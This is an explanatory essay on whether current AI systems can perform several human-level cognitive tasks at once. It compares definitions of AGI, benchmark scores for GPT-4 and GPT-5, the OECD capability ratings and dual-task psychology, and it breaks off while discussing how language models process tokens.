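# Can Current AI Systems Do Several Human-Level Cognitive Tasks at Once? The Evidence and the Gap to Artificial General Intelligence

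## What the claim says and what would refute it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Researchers and companies define it differently and disagree about whether it is decades away, a few years away or, as some declared in 2026, already here. Its usual opposite is narrow AI, which handles one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or recognising faces.

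Reference works tend to explain the difference between narrow AI and AGI with a claim about current systems. According to TechTarget's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an AGI would perform human-level tasks "that no existing computer can achieve". Larson (2023), in *Artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, an entry in the EBSCO library service, limits narrow AI to "one or more specific tasks" and treats AGI as not yet achieved. Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an IBM explainer updated in July 2026, describe "nearly all current AI" as "narrow". In everyday conversation, people shorten this to the claim that no existing AI system can perform several human-level cognitive tasks at once.

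The three explainers illustrate the claim but are not evidence for it, because none of them reports a test and their arguments about language models mostly concern GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. They also differ slightly in what they deny. TechTarget accepts that today's AI "can perform many tasks" and denies only that it performs them at a human level, which is harder to refute than the claim that AI can do only "one task at a time". "At once" can also mean four different things, and distinguishing them requires a few terms.

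### Some terms

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and often images and sound. Most current general-purpose AI products run on one. A model's context window is the text and other input it can take into account at one time, measured in tokens, which are word fragments or their equivalents in other media. Anything outside the window does not affect the answer unless software puts it back in.

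An agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes such a loop for Gato, a DeepMind system that could play video games. The game console supplies a picture of the screen, software turns the picture into tokens, the network produces tokens that stand for a button press, and the console returns a new picture. Gato's context window held 1,024 tokens.

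The harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, its memory and the format of its inputs, makes it harder to judge what an AI can do. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, compare the problem to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools, partly because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together. But some tests then stop measuring what they were meant to measure. For example, a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of web search if the system can go online. The researchers argue that the people in the comparison group should at least have the same tools.

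A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test under the same conditions. The choice of group can decide whether a system counts as "human-level". Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, the Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", count only adults who already have the skill being tested. Hardly anyone in a representative sample can translate Finnish into Japanese, so a mediocre program would beat nearly everyone in it, but the same program might rank near the bottom among people who know both languages.

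### Four readings of "several tasks at once"

An assistant that translates documents, writes code, processes video and keeps its user's appointment list would refute the claim under some interpretations but not others.

On the loosest reading, the claim is about breadth, or whether one system can reach human level on several separate tasks set one after another. Testers could give an assistant a contract to translate, a program to write, a recorded lecture to summarise and a week of appointments to manage, all on successive days, and grade each result against people who do such work. If the assistant does about as well as they do on several of these tasks, the claim is false in this sense. The tasks must differ widely, since success at fifty variants of chess would prove little.

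The claim also requires one system to do all the tasks. Reed and colleagues distinguish between a design that engineers train from scratch for each task and a single network that uses the same weights (the numbers it acquires in training) for every task. That distinction explains a contradiction between two of the explainers. Larson writes that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, can play only chess, while Bergmann and Downie list it among the strongest players of Go. The same AlphaZero design learned both games, but with a separate set of weights for each, so each trained network plays only one.

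The claim can also mean that a system can combine several abilities in one task. For example, a user might show the assistant a video in which an engineer points at a fault on a screen and explains it in Portuguese, then ask for a repaired program. This task requires seeing, translating and coding. Burnell and colleagues include such combinations in their list of ten cognitive faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites, which they include because a full account of a system must show how well it applies several faculties "in unison".

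Human-level success on such a task would refute the claim in this sense, but only if the task requires all of its parts. If the engineer's words alone reveal the fault, the test has measured only language. Testers have to remove one part at a time, for example by blanking the picture, and check that the score drops.

Concurrency, in which one system carries on two or more separate tasks during the same period, comes closest to the plain sense of "at once". Suppose an AI assistant is translating a long report while monitoring a video feed of the front door, and must remind its user about a dentist appointment at three o'clock. Halfway through the translation, an email moves the appointment to half past two. The taxonomy of Burnell and colleagues covers several of the abilities this requires. Attention capacity is the amount of information a system can focus on simultaneously, cognitive flexibility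 includes switching between tasks, and prospective memory is remembering to do a planned thing when the cue for it arrives.

To try to refute the claim, testers would measure the assistant on each task alone and then on all of them together. The drop in performance is called the dual-task cost. People's performance drops too, so the assistant only needs to do about as well as people under the same load.

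Testers need to decide what counts as one system before they look at the scores. A company can run a thousand copies of a model side by side, with one copy translating and another watching the door. The copies work concurrently, as the staff of a call centre do, but this doesn't show whether a single copy can handle two tasks at once. If one copy hands out the work and collects the results, the arrangement looks more like one system, and the advice to test systems whole is a reason to count it as one.

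Under the last reading, full coverage, the claim is that no system reaches human level on all or nearly all cognitive tasks, including those it does worst. This reverses the burden of proof, because one well-documented failure is enough to sustain the claim. By contrast, one well-documented success would refute the claim about combination or concurrency, and a handful would refute the claim about breadth. Morris and colleagues give nearly the same rule, that one can show a system is not an AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot adequately perform. Our assistant might pass every test so far and still be unable to learn the office's new filing rules on Friday and apply them on Monday.

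To refute the claim, a system would need something like the second of three profiles that Burnell and colleagues sketch, which is a score above the median of the human sample on all ten faculties. (Their most demanding profile requires the 99th percentile on all ten.) Most people would not pass this either. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them, since (1/2)^10 = 1/1,024. The actual share is higher because people who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recounts. But it could reach one half only if the same people were above the median on everything. Morris and colleagues similarly guess that the pass mark for generality will be a very high percentage of tasks but probably not 100%, because individual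 humans' abilities are uneven too.

The allowance has limits. A person who falls below the median in spatial reasoning can usually still read a map. AI systems are often far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others, and they may fail tasks that almost every adult can do. So the size of the worst gap matters, as well as whether there is one.

### What AGI would have to be

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in 1997, in Mark Gubrud's paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud warned that if advanced AI fully automated military production, it would destabilise a confrontation between roughly equal powers. His definition, as Morris and colleagues quote it, covers systems that rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed" and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need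 a human intelligence.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, did not know of Gubrud's paper when he proposed the same term in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. According to Burnell and colleagues, the book described systems with some self-understanding that solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones "that they didn't know about at the time of their creation". Morris and colleagues describe Legg and Goertzel's idea more simply, as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. They point out that this does not specify which tasks or which people.

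Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that researchers adopted the term "artificial general intelligence" because they felt the field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess and lost sight of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that dismissed everyone else's work as trivial, though some of that work on games later helped the field advance.

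Definitions of AGI have also moved away from physical skill over the years. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and also "grease a car". Robots kept failing at laundry and doorknobs, and by Mitchell's account AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. This change affects what counts as a counterexample. Bergmann and Downie object that current models cannot "also learn to drive a car". Under most definitions the failure to learn matters, but the failure to drive matters only if the definition still includes physical skill. Morris and colleagues hold that physical ability adds to a system's generality but is not required for AGI.

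OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the best-known company definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This requires systems to outperform humans rather than match them, but only at most work, and it excludes anything nobody pays for. Morris and colleagues like the measurable yardstick but doubt that it captures artistic creativity or emotional intelligence. They also worry that it seems to require deployment, so that a system able to do a job would not count if law or custom kept it from doing so. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a vaguer definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work. By 2026 the term AGI had become less prominent in the company's principles, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Other definitions are based on economic effects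 such as $100 billion in profits, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Google DeepMind's bar for artificial general intelligence is the ability to do any cognitive task a person can do. Burnell and colleagues describe the milestone as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities that humans have". This wording amounts to full coverage, so a system that lacked one faculty would not qualify even if it already did most paid work.

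Other definitions put the weight on learning or on a list of feats. For Murray Shanahan, an AGI is not specialised but can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a frequent critic of the industry, asks for flexibility and reliability and proposes five trials:

- understanding a film
- understanding a novel
- cooking in an arbitrary kitchen
- writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines
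- turning mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form

Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues, who collected these proposals, doubt that passing Marcus's five trials would be enough for AGI. They regard Suleyman's test as too narrow and somewhat dangerous, since it rewards only profit. Others score AI on sets of human cognitive tests or, like the AI researcher François Chollet, define intelligence by how efficiently a system learns.

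None of these definitions requires a system to do two tasks during the same period. They concern how many tasks a system can do, how well it does them, and sometimes how readily it learns new ones. Someone who says AI is not AGI because it cannot do several tasks "at once" is therefore either using the phrase loosely to mean breadth or full coverage, or adding a condition that the usual definitions lack. Concurrency is still worth testing because real jobs involve interruptions, but failing such a test would not by itself settle whether a system is an AGI.

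Some psychologists reject the idea of general intelligence altogether. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American. She argues that being good at one thing can make a mind worse at another. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. If she is right, it would be strange to expect full coverage from any one mind. Her objection doesn't rule out claims about breadth, combination and concurrency, because these can be tested by comparing AI systems with particular people on particular tasks.

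### Performance against generality

In "Levels of AGI", Morris and colleagues try to put the rival definitions on one chart. They rate a system by its performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and its generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches a given performance threshold. They describe the placements below, which date from September 2023, as approximate.

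| Level | Performance threshold | Narrow systems | General systems (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | Not yet achieved |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
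| 4. Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | Not yet achieved |

Level 0 covers things that are not AI, such as a pocket calculator. To earn a general rating, a system must reach the threshold on most cognitive tasks and may exceed it on some. The two dimensions are independent, so AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, is still rated narrow even though it outperforms every scientist at that task.

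The chart shows how two informed people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether AGI exists. Morris and colleagues place the Legg, Shanahan and Suleyman definitions roughly at Competent AGI, and OpenAI's charter closer to Exceptional AGI, two levels higher. When Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGIs, they were describing what the chart labels Emerging AGI. That label is a little generous, since those systems fell short of the median skilled adult on most tasks.

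The chart can't serve as a test because it doesn't specify which tasks make up the range, what share of them a system must pass, or whether some, such as learning a new skill, are required. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this and offer no benchmark. Anyone who places a newer model in the right-hand column has to decide these points, and two people can decide them differently in good faith.

### From Deep Blue to GPT-4

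The claim was true for a long time. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, fit it under all four readings. So did DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol in a five-game Go match in 2016. Each was stronger than almost any human at one game and could do nothing else.

Gato was deliberately built to do the opposite. Reed and colleagues turned many kinds of data into one stream of tokens, including text, patches of images, button presses and the forces in a robot's joints. They then trained a single network of about 1.2 billion weights to predict the next token of text or action. Gato learned 604 distinct tasks. Using the same weights throughout, it captioned pictures, chatted, played Atari games and stacked blocks with a real robot arm.

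The count of 604 tasks doesn't show how well Gato did them. It passed half of the "expert" score on more than 450, which leaves up to about a quarter below that mark. The expert was a specialist program whose play had supplied the training data, not a person, and a score of 0% meant random behaviour. On the Atari games, which do have a human comparison, Gato reached or beat the average human score on 23 and more than doubled it on 11. A network of the same size trained only on Atari beat the average human on 44. Breadth therefore hurt performance, at least at that size, which Reed and colleagues had kept small so that Gato could control the robot in real time. In conversation, its replies were usually relevant but often superficial or wrong.

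Gato also could not learn a new task just by being shown it, because its context window was too short to hold a useful demonstration. Its weights needed further training. After training on 500 human demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, about two and three-quarter hours of data, it succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts, so Gato's earlier training on other tasks had helped. But the earlier training brought no benefit on an Atari boxing game that the team had left out of that training.

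Gato, released in 2022, refutes the crudest form of the claim, that an AI system can perform only the one task it was built for. It refutes the breadth reading only if 23 Atari games count as 23 tasks. It seems fairer to treat them as one family, since they share the same kind of screen and the same buttons, and outside that family Gato was either weak or not compared with people. It also did not do its tasks concurrently, since the context determined whether it was playing a game or chatting.

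GPT-3 and GPT-4, OpenAI's language models of 2020 and 2023, made it much harder to distinguish narrow from general AI, because a user could set them a new task by describing it in a sentence. All three explainers classify GPT-4 as narrow AI, but for different reasons. TechTarget does so because the output is often flawed, although the same text credits the GPT models with consistently emulating "general human intelligence". This objection is about performance, so measurement can settle it. Larson objects that GPT-4 cannot play high-level chess, which is relevant to whether it can do every cognitive task but not to whether it can do many, and most people cannot play high-level chess either.

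Bergmann and Downie argue that whatever GPT-4 appears to do, it stays close to its one real task of predicting the next word. No observation could count against this argument, because if the training objective defines the task, any system that learns by prediction is narrow, whatever it can do. Gato, for example, was also predicting the next token when it moved a robot arm. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by judging systems on what they can accomplish rather than how they work, and it seems right to judge a claim about what AI can "perform" by the same standard.

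By that standard, the argument in 2023 was mostly about level of performance. Microsoft researchers wrote that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI, while OpenAI executives, by Larson's account, dismissed the idea. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig pointed to the range of topics, tasks, languages and media that the models could handle. Morris and colleagues accepted that range but replied that the models also had to be reliable, since a model that can write code but often gets it wrong is not yet good enough. They still judged the language models of September 2023 to be Competent, or level with the median skilled adult, at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy. If they were right, the breadth reading was already doubtful three years ago, though their judgment was an expert estimate rather than a controlled comparison with people.

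## Human cognitive tests applied to AI systems

Psychologists have measured human abilities with standardised tests for more than a century, and some AI researchers now adapt those tests for machines. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) used them to score OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 57%. They define AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in cognitive tasks as a well-educated adult, which corresponds to a score of 100%.

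### Ten domains worth 10% each

The score follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory comes from factor analysis, in which researchers give many different tests to a large group of people and work out which scores tend to rise and fall together. For example, people who know many words usually also know many facts, but vocabulary is a weaker predictor of how well someone can rotate a shape in their head. Psychologists infer that tests whose scores rise and fall together draw on the same ability.

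The theory has three layers. At the bottom are dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction, associative memory and spatial scanning. Psychologists group these into broad abilities, such as working memory and visual processing. The broad abilities also correlate with one another, and the top layer is a general factor, *g*, that accounts for the correlation. Almost all major intelligence tests now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the most empirically validated model of human cognition, though they also refer readers to psychologists who criticise it. (Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory, is one of their co-authors.)

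They turned the broad abilities into ten domains and weighted each at 10%, so the points in each column below add up to the total score.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Recognising letters, understanding documents, composing and correcting text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
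| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems without a learned routine | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in active attention | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new information and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling stored knowledge fluently and without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding, reasoning about and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
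| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple cognitive tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues divide each domain's points among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning has two points for deduction, four for induction, two for theory of mind (working out what other people know and believe), one for planning and one for adaptation. The adaptation test is a card-sorting game in which the player must infer a hidden rule from feedback on whether each move was right. GPT-5 missed the adaptation point and earned two of the four induction points. In auditory processing, it earned all four points for transcribing speech and none for rhythm, musical judgement or telling speech sounds apart.

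The ten domains contain 47 of these narrower abilities. GPT-5 has full marks on 21, partial marks on eight and no marks on 18, an uneven pattern that researchers call a jagged profile. GPT-4 had full marks on ten.

A system that scores zero may still have some of the ability being tested. The tables contain only whole points, and GPT-5 earned none on seven of the ten speed tests, even though Hendrycks and colleagues describe its handling of images and sound as slow rather than absent. Full marks represent a highly proficient person who has mastered everything in the domain, which is more than one would expect of a typical graduate. People grade systems by hand against the framework's task descriptions, using the best available tests, so different graders could arrive at different totals. Burnell and colleagues name the framework among the existing efforts that "lack robust comparisons to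 human performance".

Even so, the results count heavily against the breadth reading of the claim. GPT-5 met a demanding standard in reading and writing and in mathematics, two very different domains. It also received full marks for several abilities in other domains, including deduction, planning and speech recognition. Anyone defending the breadth reading would have to argue that the graders were far too generous or that "several" means most of the ten domains.

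The same table supports the full-coverage reading, because a score of zero on long-term memory storage is well below human level by any reasonable standard. An adult who retained nothing from one day to the next would need constant care.

Neither score is for a 2026 model. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Results from newer models cannot invalidate the evidence against the breadth reading, but one of those models may have scored above zero on memory storage.

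### Averages and weakest links

The 57% total is a plain average, so strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this could mislead people. A system could score 90% overall but 0% on memory storage, and this form of amnesia would severely limit what it could do. They recommend reporting the whole profile alongside the total.

Another option is the geometric mean. Instead of adding the ten scores and dividing by ten, one multiplies them and takes the tenth root. With each domain marked out of 100, GPT-5's results are:

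- Plain average: (90 + 100 + 100 + 70 + 40 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30) / 10 = 57
- Geometric mean: (90 × 100 × 100 × 70 × 40 × 0 × 40 × 40 × 60 × 30)^(1/10) = 0

Because one score is zero, the product would be zero even if GPT-5 had full marks in the other nine domains.

Which measure is better depends on whether the work needs the abilities together. Suppose a job has ten steps, each of which relies on a different ability and succeeds or fails independently. The chance of finishing the job is the product of the ten separate chances, and if one of them is zero, the job never gets done. An assistant that forgets its instructions every night can't run a month-long project, however good its calculus is. But suppose instead that ten customers each bring a task with one step. An assistant that always fails one of the tasks still satisfies nine customers, and the plain average describes this correctly.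 So a weakest-link measure suits combination and full coverage, while an average comes closer to breadth. (This is only a rough guide, since the domain scores are not probabilities of success.)

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise. He argues that human abilities depend on one another, so that a poor working memory, for example, holds back reasoning, and that an AI's score should therefore reward balance. His measure uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

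M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores. M_p is the plain average when p = 1 and approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest of the ten scores. Fourati averages M_p over values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24% on this measure and GPT-4 scores 7%.

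Most of the difference between 24% and 57% comes from GPT-5's zero in memory storage. Without that domain, its plain average is 63% and its geometric mean is 58%, so the other nine scores are uneven, but not drastically. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would get about 38% from Fourati's formula, compared with a plain average of 90%.

The zero also makes the formula for the geometric mean break down, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number and reports a mean of 16% for GPT-5. That result depends mostly on the number he picked. A replacement a thousand times smaller would have halved it to 8%, and without any replacement it is zero. Fourati also gives GPT-5's plain average as 58% rather than 57%.

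Small changes in the data have equally large effects. If GPT-5 had scored 1% on memory storage instead of 0%, its geometric mean would have been 39%, while its plain average would have risen only from 57% to 57.1%. Hendrycks and colleagues at one point describe this score as "near 0%". If they had treated long-term memory storage and retrieval as one domain out of nine, the geometric mean would have been 54%, even though GPT-5's abilities would be the same.

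Fourati also applies geometric means inside each domain. This lowers GPT-5's auditory processing score from 60% to about 1%, because it scored zero on rhythm and music, and he concludes that even the 24% is optimistic. This seems to take the idea too far. A secretary who types up interviews doesn't need to keep a beat, so a failure at rhythm is weak evidence about speech recognition. He also supports the measure by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to the roughly 18% that a version of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. But a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are different quantities, so it isn't clear why they should match.

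Fourati accepts that no single number can capture general intelligence and suggests publishing the plain average beside his own. For the full-coverage reading, the lowest domain score is more useful than any average, if the tests behind it are sound.

### Does a workaround count as an ability?

An AI assistant can score zero for memory storage and still seem to remember what people told it. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute much of this apparent memory to what they call "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to make up for a weakness.

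One contortion is to use a long context window in place of memory. A programmer can load an entire codebase into the window, and the model can answer questions about the code as if it had learned it. Hendrycks and colleagues give credit for this under other headings, such as reading long documents. They don't count it as memory storage because it takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated context.

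The other contortion is using search in place of recall. In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up relevant passages and puts them into the context window before the model answers. This reduces invented facts, but according to Hendrycks and colleagues, it also makes it harder to see that the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training and has no lasting memory of its own interactions.

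One might object that a system has an ability even if it relies on a workaround. We still consider people able to keep appointments if they use a diary. Burnell and colleagues take a similar view of memory. They think testers should measure how well a system keeps track of information over time, regardless of how it stores that information.

The sample questions that Hendrycks and colleagues give for memory storage are a good test of the objection. In one, the user asks for an address mentioned earlier in the day. An assistant that saves and searches its conversations could answer this, and if it did so as reliably as a person, withholding the point would be hard to justify. In another, the user asks for a balance sheet in the new format "discussed this week", so the assistant has to find the discussion, work out what was agreed and apply it. The framework also includes rules and preferences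 that a system must apply without a reminder. Search helps less with these because the assistant must first detect that there is something to look up.

So the objection seems right if the workaround passes the same test a person would have to pass, over the same period and with the same tools, but not if it has only passed an easier version. Recalling one address from this morning is not good evidence that an assistant could learn a month of office practice. Hendrycks and colleagues worry mainly about that inference, because people who make it will misjudge how soon AGI will arrive. They suggest that a real memory might be a small add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, but a claim about what AI can do gives no reason to require that design.

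### Do the tests measure the same thing in machines?

A harder problem is construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is meant to. Human tests can be short because human abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who can repeat a long list of digits backwards, for example, probably has a good working memory in general. The same inference is risky for a machine. GPT-4 received full marks for working memory in text but none in sound or images.

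Some evidence suggests that the abilities of AI systems are also correlated with one another. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, which found that many capabilities of AI systems are highly correlated with the computing power used to train them. But this only shows that models with more training tend to be better at many things. It doesn't show that a test measures the same ability in a model as in a person, and a model can outrank other models on every test while still having gaps that no healthy adult has.

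The format of a test can also cause a real but misleading failure. In one reading task, the tester asks which letter is missing from "do_r". GPT-4 got no marks for letters but full marks for writing, a combination that would suggest an unusual disorder in a person. GPT-4's letter score largely reflects the input format, because the model receives text as tokens rather than separate letters. The score is therefore a poor guide to the rest of its reading.

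Contamination has the opposite effect. If a model's training data included the test questions or very similar ones, a high score may only show that it remembers the answers. Hendrycks and colleagues note that AI companies sometimes train on material close to the tests, and they recommend that evaluators reword questions or write new ones of the same kind. Contamination casts more doubt on GPT-5's full marks in mathematics than on its zero in memory storage, because memory storage involves new information that training data could not contain, such as the name of someone the user met yesterday.

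The choice of domains is also open to dispute. The examples are all in English, the framework leaves out physical skills, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable. They also made speed a full domain, where GPT-5 lost seven points.

### Google DeepMind's protocol

The protocol that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 addresses several of these problems. Its ten faculties, eight basic and two composite, partly overlap with the CHC domains but include attention, metacognition and social cognition as separate faculties. The researchers leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want testers to measure it too.

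Each faculty needs many tasks that vary in format and in how difficult people find them. The tasks should target specific abilities so that a low score points to a specific weakness. Testers should keep the questions private so that no developer can train on them, and an independent third party should check the tasks and the results. The human sample then does the same tasks under the same conditions.

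Testers next calculate an overall score on each faculty for the AI system and for every person in the sample. They could combine the task results directly or use item response theory, a statistical method that accounts for how hard each question is. The system's position in the profile is the percentage of people it outperforms. Burnell and colleagues also want a margin of error around each estimate, partly because an AI system can produce very different results when it repeats the same task.

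Percentiles are based on measured human performance, which is an advantage over the points used by Hendrycks and colleagues. They can still mislead when people's scores are bunched together. If nearly every adult recalls an address perfectly, a system that gets it right 95% of the time will rank near the bottom. On a task that nearly everyone does badly, a system can reach the 90th percentile and still be wrong most of the time. A profile would be easier to interpret if testers also published the raw scores.

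The three profiles in the paper are hypothetical and are not evidence about any actual model. Burnell and colleagues explain that existing benchmarks can't support a reliable profile, because tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition have large gaps and many of the good tests are public. Google DeepMind is working with academic researchers to build private ones. No one has yet shown how a weakness in each faculty affects real work, either. Burnell and colleagues expect, for example, that a system that plans badly will struggle with long tasks, but they say this still needs empirical testing.

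### The OECD's ratings

The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation that runs the PISA school tests, released a beta version of its nine AI capability indicators in June 2025. Its staff and more than 50 outside experts spent five years developing them. Each indicator rates AI on a scale from 1 to 5. Level 1 covers things AI solved long ago, and at level 5 AI can replicate every aspect of the human ability. To earn a level, AI must show most of the abilities described there consistently and reliably.

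According to the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, AI was at level 3 in four areas:

- language
- creativity
- vision
- knowledge, learning and memory

It was at level 2 in the other five:

- social interaction
- problem solving
- metacognition and critical thinking
- manipulation of objects
- robotic intelligence

These ratings describe AI as it was in November 2024, well before GPT-5. The experts considered an early preview of o1, an OpenAI "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers, and still found language models too unreliable for level 3 in problem solving. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* leaves later reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, to the next edition. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* lists updating the indicators as a priority for 2026. A 2026 working paper from the same project, *The OECD AI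 exposure measure*, compares the indicators with the requirements of different occupations. It finds AI closest to routine information processing and administrative work, and furthest from jobs that require contextual judgement and responsibility.

The ratings can't show whether any single system could do several of these tasks, even in 2024, because they describe the best AI of any kind in each area. The level 3 rating for creativity is based on systems such as AlphaZero, while the experts put typical language models at level 2. The rating for problem solving is based on specialised programs for jobs such as planning deliveries, and the ratings for physical skills are based on robots. Even if every indicator were at level 5, each system might still be able to do only one of these things.

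Ratings at levels 2 and 3 also don't show that AI is roughly halfway to human ability. The OECD says the ratings cluster there partly because it built the scales with past achievements on the lower levels and unsolved problems on the upper ones. The steps between levels need not be equal, and the experts didn't always agree on where a problem belongs. For example, they put overcoming hallucination, the invention of false information, at level 5 on the knowledge scale, but the critical evaluation of knowledge at level 3 on the metacognition scale.

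The OECD and Hendrycks and colleagues describe much the same weakness in AI memory, though their scores differ. The OECD gives AI 3 out of 5 for knowledge, learning and memory, while Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-5 zero for memory storage. The OECD's level 3 covers systems that can process huge amounts of data and generalise from what they know but can't learn in real time. Its scale combines existing knowledge with new learning, so a system with strong existing knowledge can earn a middling grade without learning anything new.

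## Experiments on doing two or more tasks at the same time

The cognitive tests described so far give a system one task at a time, so they can't show whether it can do two at the same time. Psychologists study this in people with dual-task experiments, in which participants do two tasks separately and then together.

### How people cope with two tasks

In one version of the experiment, which takes about a second, a person hears a tone and says "high" or "low", then sees a letter and presses the matching key. If the letter comes well after the tone, each response takes as long as it would alone. As the gap shrinks, the key press gets slower, even though the two tasks use different senses and different muscles. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. Alan Welford proposed in 1952 that people have a single channel for such decisions, and Harold Pashler refined the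 idea in a 1994 review. In his account, people can see the letter while still dealing with the tone, and can press a key while speaking, but they choose only one response at a time.

Suppose each task takes P milliseconds to perceive, C to choose a response and M to carry it out, and the letter appears g milliseconds after the tone. The choice about the letter can't start until the person has seen the letter and finished choosing a response to the tone. Counting from the appearance of the letter, the second response takes

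RT₂ = max(P + C, g + P) + C + M − g

With made-up values of P = 100, C = 150 and M = 100 milliseconds, a gap of 300 milliseconds gives a response time of 350 milliseconds, the same as for the letter alone. A gap of 50 milliseconds gives a response time of 450 milliseconds.

The dual n-back test makes similar demands for minutes at a time. Every few seconds, a square appears somewhere on a screen while a voice speaks a letter. When n is 2, the player must report separately whether the square's position and the letter match those from two steps earlier. The player therefore has to remember two short lists and update both at every step. Most people get noticeably worse as n rises to 3 or 4.

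Practice reduces how much people's performance drops when they do some pairs of tasks at once, and a few people seem to avoid the drop entirely. Jason Watson and David Strayer reported in 2010 that 2.5% of 200 people could drive a simulator while solving memory and arithmetic problems over a phone without getting worse at either, while the rest got worse at one or both.

So a system can perform worse on two tasks together than on each alone and still multitask at a human level. For example, a system that translates far better than most people could lose a third of its accuracy while monitoring a video feed and still outperform a person doing both. For a claim about human-level tasks, how well the system does both tasks together matters more than how much its performance drops.

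### How a language model could do two tasks together

A language model processes all the tokens of a prompt together, and each position can draw on the ones before it. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, adding each token to the text before producing the next. If a user asks it to translate a letter and check a sum, it can take in both requests together but cannot write both answers at once. This loosely resembles Pashler's account of people, although the bottleneck for people is in choosing a response, while for a model it is in writing one.

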